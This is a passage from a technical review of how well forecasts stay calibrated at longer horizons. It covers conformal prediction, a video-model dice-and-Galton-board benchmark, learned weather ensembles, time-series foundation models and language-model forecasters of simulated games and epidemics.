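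AcMCP often gave narrower intervals than a version that didn't link the horizons, especially further ahead, with similar coverage, both in simulations and on electricity demand and restaurant spending data. El Halabi and Brandt say the simulations went only three steps ahead. *conformalForecast* (2026), the paper on the accompanying software, notes that the adjustment is meant to narrow the intervals, not to strengthen the guarantee. Longer horizons still need more history and have a larger error term from the delay.

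Another approach chooses the levels for all horizons together. *Optimization-Based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (Li, Menacho and Rodríguez, 2025) keeps each horizon's level within a limited distance of the one the ordinary update gives, which preserves the long-run guarantee. Within those limits, the method uses past cases with similar forecasts to pick the combination of levels that should work best. On recorded car trajectories, this made the standard adaptive method's prediction regions 16% smaller, with almost the same calibration error. Across five datasets, performance on the worst stretch of data still generally declined at longer horizons.

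The scores stayed similar when the updates that respond to misses were switched off. On these datasets, then, most of the benefit came from knowing how errors at different horizons are related, and little from adapting to change. The results therefore provide limited evidence about changing conditions.

Short forecasts could in principle give a much earlier warning than these methods can get from long ones. After 100 steps of the new wind, the balloon's average one-step error is about 0.3 metres per step, give or take 0.1. If the wind keeps blowing, the next 100-step forecast needs a correction of about 30 metres, give or take 10. The first 100-step forecast made since the wind began can only now be scored. But this calculation works only if you know that the error is a steady drift that accumulates. If the same average came from a sensor that reads 0.3 metres too high, the right correction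 at step 100 would be 0.3 metres.

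## Do large generative models produce calibrated futures?

A large generative model can produce many different futures from the same starting point. If a video model generates 600 videos of a die roll and about 100 show a six, its samples give the right odds without an ensemble, a probe or a correction. With enough scale and data, such sampling might make the four views unnecessary. So far, calibration depends on the kind of system. The best learned weather ensembles are close to calibrated, video models are far from it, and models that forecast time series or world events often do worse at longer horizons.

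### Dice, cards and falling balls on video

*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz et al., 2026) tested six video models on nine scenes with known odds. The researchers all work at Odyssey, which develops world models, and the six models come from other companies. They have released their code, so others can repeat the test.

Each scene starts from one image and a text prompt. Someone who knew the exact position and speed of a tumbling die could predict how it lands, but an image doesn't show them precisely enough. The right forecast is therefore a spread of outcomes:

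- On two Galton boards, one photographic and one drawn, a ball bounces left or right off ten rows of pegs and lands in one of 11 bins. The middle bin has a 24.6% chance and the outermost bins about 0.1% each.
- A ball enters a symmetric fork, a person reaches a T-junction, and a double pendulum swings. Left and right each have a 50% chance.
- A die, the suit of a playing card and a lottery ball numbered 1 to 20 each have equally likely outcomes.
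- A roulette ball has an 18/37 chance of landing on red, the same for black, and a 1/37 chance of green.

Every model made 32 videos of each scene from the same image and prompt, changing only the random seed. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified the outcome of each video three times, and the majority answer counted. Gemini's answers matched a human's on 152 of 162 videos.

Sadeghi and colleagues report two scores. Scorability is the share of videos with a clear outcome, which excludes a Galton board with several balls or a card that shows both hearts and clubs. Calibration is the total variation distance between the outcomes of the scoreable videos and the true odds:

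TV = ½ Σ |share of videos with outcome i − true probability of outcome i|.

The distance is the share of probability in the wrong place. For example, the die landed on the same face in all 32 of Veo 3.1's dice videos. A fair die lands on that face 1/6 of the time, so 5/6 of the probability is misplaced and the distance is 0.83.

In the table, an asterisk marks a distance that is unlikely to be due to chance, after correcting for the number of tests. A dash means three or fewer videos had a clear outcome.

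| Scene | WAN-2.7 | SeeDance-2.0 | HappyHorse | Veo 3.1 | Runway Gen-4.5 | Cosmos3-Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galton board, photographic | 0.71* | 0.27 | 0.58* | – | 0.37 | 0.50* |
| Galton board, drawn | 0.75* | 0.66* | 0.68* | 0.49 | 0.20* | – |
| Ball in a fork | 0.25* | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.24* | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Person at a junction | 0.21* | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.50* | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Double pendulum | – | – | – | – | – | – |
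| Die | 0.68* | 0.42* | 0.80* | 0.83* | 0.40* | 0.28* |
| Card suit | 0.58* | 0.50* | 0.50* | 0.50* | – | – |
| Lottery ball | 0.69* | 0.40 | 0.95* | 0.90* | 0.50* | 0.70 |
| Roulette colour | 0.26* | 0.12* | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.47* |
| Average scorability | 74% | 78% | 76% | 62% | 57% | 40% |

Of the 44 combinations with enough videos to test, 28 were significantly miscalibrated, including all six models on the die. The miscalibrated models usually put too much probability on a few outcomes. On the Galton boards, for instance, most models sent far too many balls to the middle bins. No model was best on every test, and none reliably kept the double pendulum intact.

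The benchmark's overall score combines both faults. It subtracts the distance that chance would produce, counts every unscoreable video as a complete failure, and averages over the nine scenes. A perfect model would score between about −0.04 and 0.04. SeeDance-2.0 had the best score, 0.39. Even if every unclear video had shown the outcome that most helped its model, the lowest score would still be 0.08. The ranking is less certain, because Runway's score could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.38 depending on what its unclear videos would have shown.

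### What 32 videos can reveal

Even a perfectly calibrated model would have a distance above zero, because 32 rolls of a fair die won't land equally often on all six faces. The expected distance for the die is about 0.16, and it grows with more outcomes or fewer usable videos. Cosmos3-Super made only seven usable lottery videos, which can cover at most seven of the 20 numbers, so its distance had to be at least 0.65. Its measured distance of 0.70 is therefore not evidence of poor calibration.

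Sadeghi and colleagues therefore compare each result with 50,000 simulated sets of draws from the true odds. Their χ² statistic gives extra weight to deviations in rare outcomes, which is why Runway's small distance on the drawn Galton board is significant while Veo's larger one is not.

With 32 videos, the test reliably detects only large faults. It has an 80% chance of detecting a fault at the fork only if the model sends the ball down the same side about 74% of the time. On the Galton boards, nearly half of the model's probability has to be in the wrong place for the same chance of detection.

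Passing the test doesn't prove calibration either. HappyHorse sent the ball left 15 times and right 15 times, a perfect score, but the model's true chance of sending it left could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. More videos would narrow that range. Each scene also has only one starting image, so a model that sends the ball left half the time at every fork would pass, even if it did the same at a fork that leans to one side.

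CaliBench scores only how each video ends, and all the videos lasted three to five seconds. It therefore can't show whether calibration gets worse over longer horizons.

### Why the video odds go wrong

One cause seems to be the starting picture, which shows the die's 1 and 5 faces. SeeDance rolled a 1 in 56% of its videos and a 2 in only 3%. It produced a 2 in three of five attempts when the prompt specified one, so it can draw that face but otherwise does so too rarely. HappyHorse may have a more basic problem, because it never produced a 2, 3, 4 or 6 in 30 videos whose prompts each specified a face.

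Another cause is a setting called classifier-free guidance, which makes a video match its prompt more closely. Sadeghi and colleagues varied it for Cosmos3-Super, the only one of the six models that allowed this. With strong guidance, every dice video had a clear outcome, but the distance was 0.51. The weakest guidance reduced the distance to 0.17, no more than expected from a fair die, but only 66% of the videos were usable. This result, from one model and one scene, suggests that part of the miscalibration arises when the model generates a video, and that correcting it can make individual videos worse.

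Confidence probes such as C3 can warn that a video may be wrong, but they don't change how often the model generates each outcome.

### Weather ensembles

Weather forecasters produce an ensemble of forecasts from nearly the same starting conditions and compare the spread of its members with the error that follows. *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (2025) uses this comparison as a test of reliability. If the real weather behaves like one more member of an ensemble of M forecasts, then

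average squared error of the ensemble mean = (1 + 1/M) × average variance of the members.

The spread-skill ratio divides the ensemble's spread, measured as a standard deviation, by the root-mean-square error of its mean forecast. A ratio of 1 means the spread matches the error, and a lower ratio means the ensemble is too narrow. Forecasters calculate it separately for each lead time, their term for the horizon.

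The spread of forecasts from GenCast, Google DeepMind's 2024 diffusion model, already came close to matching its forecast error. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) presents a newer DeepMind model, FGN, whose ratios of spread to error are close to 1 at all lead times. GenCast was slightly less well calibrated than FGN over the first five to seven days.

FGN's forecasts were reliable and also sharper than GenCast's. Its CRPS was better for 99.9% of the combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time, by 6.5% on average. But the spread-skill ratio averages over many places, so an ensemble that is too narrow in one region and too wide in another can still appear calibrated.

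Learned ensembles aren't always better calibrated than those that solve the equations of physics. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) compares a learned ensemble with a physics-based one, both developed by the European weather centre ECMWF. The learned ensemble's spread matched its error less well for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level, a standard measure of large-scale weather, in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics.

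### How training on the CRPS produces spread

FGN and AIFS-CRPS both learn by minimising the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The score rewards spread by subtracting a term that grows as the forecasts in an ensemble differ more from one another.

| Forecast | Average distance to the outcome | Half the average distance between two draws | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always normal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
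| One degree above or below, 50% each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two degrees above or below, 50% each | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The correct forecast scores best because its draws differ from each other as much as the possible outcomes do. Without the second term, the first two forecasts would tie, and the model would gain nothing in score by showing both possibilities. With squared error, "always normal" would score best, and the spread would collapse as it did in RWM-U, the four-legged robot's world model.

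During training, FGN makes several forecasts from the same starting weather with different random inputs and scores them against what happened. It scores each place separately, so training never directly rewards realistic patterns across a whole map.

### Extremes and a warmer climate

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* evaluates forecasts of extremes by their relative economic value, which is how much a user would save by acting on the forecast, as a share of what a perfect forecast would save. FGN matched GenCast for temperatures above the 99.99th percentile and beat it for equally rare wind speeds. These scores show that the forecasts can be useful for rare events, but not that events given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time. That is hard to check because a single place would average only 0.07 such events in a year of twice-daily forecasts.

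Climate change makes the rarest events even harder to forecast. If daily temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3°C, one degree of warming makes a 1-in-10,000 temperature about 3.5 times as common. A forecast for next week starts from the current state of the atmosphere, so it already accounts for past warming. But the hottest days may fall outside the model's training data, and a good spread-skill ratio in recent weather can't show whether its error bars will be right on those days.

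### Time-series models at each step

A time-series foundation model learns from many kinds of records and can forecast new ones, such as electricity demand or traffic, without further training. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 of these models on 55 datasets. At nine probability levels from 10% to 90%, it compared the predicted chance that an outcome would fall below a given value with the share of outcomes that did. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, for five of the models.

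| Model | All steps pooled | Average over separate steps | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Base | 5.4 | 8.3 | 15.8 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 16.5 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 17.1 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 19.4 |
| Sundial-Base | 14.7 | 16.8 | 24.1 |

Pooling across steps makes every model look better calibrated, because errors at different steps cancel. Some of the difference is sampling noise, but the difference was statistically significant for 86% of the model-dataset combinations with at least 50 forecasts. Sundial was the worst calibrated model, and its 80% intervals contained only 40% of the outcomes.

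These errors do not always grow with the horizon. Moirai-Small forecast traffic speeds in Seattle for each of the next 48 hours. Its pooled error was 0.8 points, but the error reached 38 points at some times of day.

As with the drone forecasts, a single recalibration map can't fix this. Suppose 70% of outcomes fall below the model's median at 3 a.m. and 30% at 3 p.m. Any relabelling of the median moves both shares in the same direction, so improving one makes the other worse. The paper proves that, whatever the map, the average error over separate steps is at least half the difference between its original value and the pooled error. In the Seattle case, a map fitted to earlier forecasts raised the average error on later ones from 10.5 to 11.7 points. Across all the models, such maps reduced the pooled error by 37% but the average over separate steps by only 19%.

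*Foundation or Formula?* (2026) uses simulated data to show more clearly how calibration changes as forecasts reach further ahead. The 80% intervals of Google's TimesFM-3 contained 78.8% of outcomes over steps 1 to 12 and 76.0% over steps 25 to 48. Coverage for AutoARIMA, a classical statistical method, fell from 76.0% to 72.0%. The decline is therefore modest and not unique to large models.

Feeding forecasts back into the model can make calibration much worse. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: Are Time Series Foundation Models Well-Calibrated?*, compared forecasts of the same total length made in longer or shorter blocks. Models that predicted fewer steps at a time, and so reused their own output more often, were more overconfident. Continuing each simulated path from its own values generally gave better calibration than a branching method. These results favour the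 second view, in which the model predicts distant steps directly.

A world model of patients' medical records shows a similar pattern. In *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026), the predicted risks stayed broadly in line with actual frequencies, but calibration error generally rose as the rollout got longer.

### Language models and distant events

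Evidence about language-model forecasters is thinner at long horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench includes questions about events from days to years ahead. But Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells forecasts made by people, so it has a commercial interest in how models compare with human forecasters.

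Published results also tend to report accuracy by horizon, but not calibration. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), for example, found that forecasts generally had better Brier scores closer to the event. *LEAP* (2026) compares its own method of getting forecasts from language models with another at 7, 30 and 60 days. Its method's advantage grew with the horizon on all four reported measures, but that doesn't show that either method is calibrated.

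Researchers can score forecasts about a simulated world without waiting for real events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests language models on predicting the future of computer-played strategy games. The average Brier score of nine models rose from 0.205 at the first of seven horizons to a peak of 0.287 at the fifth, then fell to 0.264 at the last.

The highest of these scores show miscalibration. A calibrated forecaster that states a probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Apart from chance in the sample of games, any excess over 0.25 comes from a gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. An average of 0.287 requires a typical gap of at least 19 percentage points, and 0.264 requires at least 12.

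More capable models may even be worse at long-range forecasts. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked 28 language models for five quantiles of quantities in these games, such as a nation's treasury. More capable models had better CRPS values at the shortest horizon (rank correlation 0.67) but worse values at the longest (−0.42). On yes-or-no questions about the same games, the more capable models did better.

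More capable models did worse because they recognised rapid growth and raised their 90th percentiles to follow it, but the growth often ended in a war or a collapse. They also did worse on simulated epidemics that grew exponentially and then declined, but better when the growth before the decline was linear.

A high upper percentile isn't necessarily a mistake, though. Every simulated epidemic ended in a decline, and Merrill and colleagues chose their records of COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation because the trend had broken. A forecaster who correctly gave continued growth a 10% chance would score badly on cases selected this way.

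The measles data are more convincing because they include every usable season in US states from 1928 to 1962, not just those with a sharp reversal. The correlation fell from 0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at twenty, but the models saw only unlabelled numbers. When 23 models were also told that the numbers described a communicable disease, their correlation at twenty weeks rose from −0.50 to −0.08. Missing context may therefore have caused much of the problem in the measles forecasts.

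Context didn't help with hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, wrote that prices in Brazil might stabilise after a currency reform, but then followed the trend and gave medians about seven million times too high.

### Which differences matter

Weather models may succeed because they train on a proper score for the whole distribution, but the evidence is mixed. GenCast is well calibrated, yet it learns by removing noise, much as video diffusion models do, rather than by minimising the CRPS. Many time-series models train on proper scores and still have large errors on new datasets. Sundial, which learns by a method related to diffusion, was the worst of the 14 models compared, but it was the only one of its kind. Isolating the effect would require training the same network with and without the score.

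Experiments have tested more directly what happens after the main training. Stronger guidance made the odds of Cosmos3-Super's dice worse. Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On simulated epidemics 210 steps ahead, greater size and post-training both worsened the CRPS. Post-training increased the CRPS at least tenfold in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger. Post-training did no such damage on series that grew steadily without a crash.

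Repeated, similar cases probably help too, though the evidence is partial. When the time-series researchers fitted their recalibration maps to randomly chosen forecasts instead of only the earliest ones, the pooled error fell by 67% instead of 37%, probably because random forecasts resemble the test cases more closely. Weather models have an unusual advantage because they learn from decades of records of the same atmosphere they later predict. A video model may have seen very few dice thrown from the position in its starting image, and a language model may have to forecast an event with no close precedent.

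Frequent verification is the least tested explanation. Developers can score a ten-day weather forecast after ten days, and new forecasts start every day, so they soon notice error bars that are too narrow. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that questions about world events often take weeks or months to resolve. They shorten the wait by asking about past dates and hiding everything published later. Dice throws would provide results faster still, since a laboratory could film thousands in a week and score a video model's odds against them during training.
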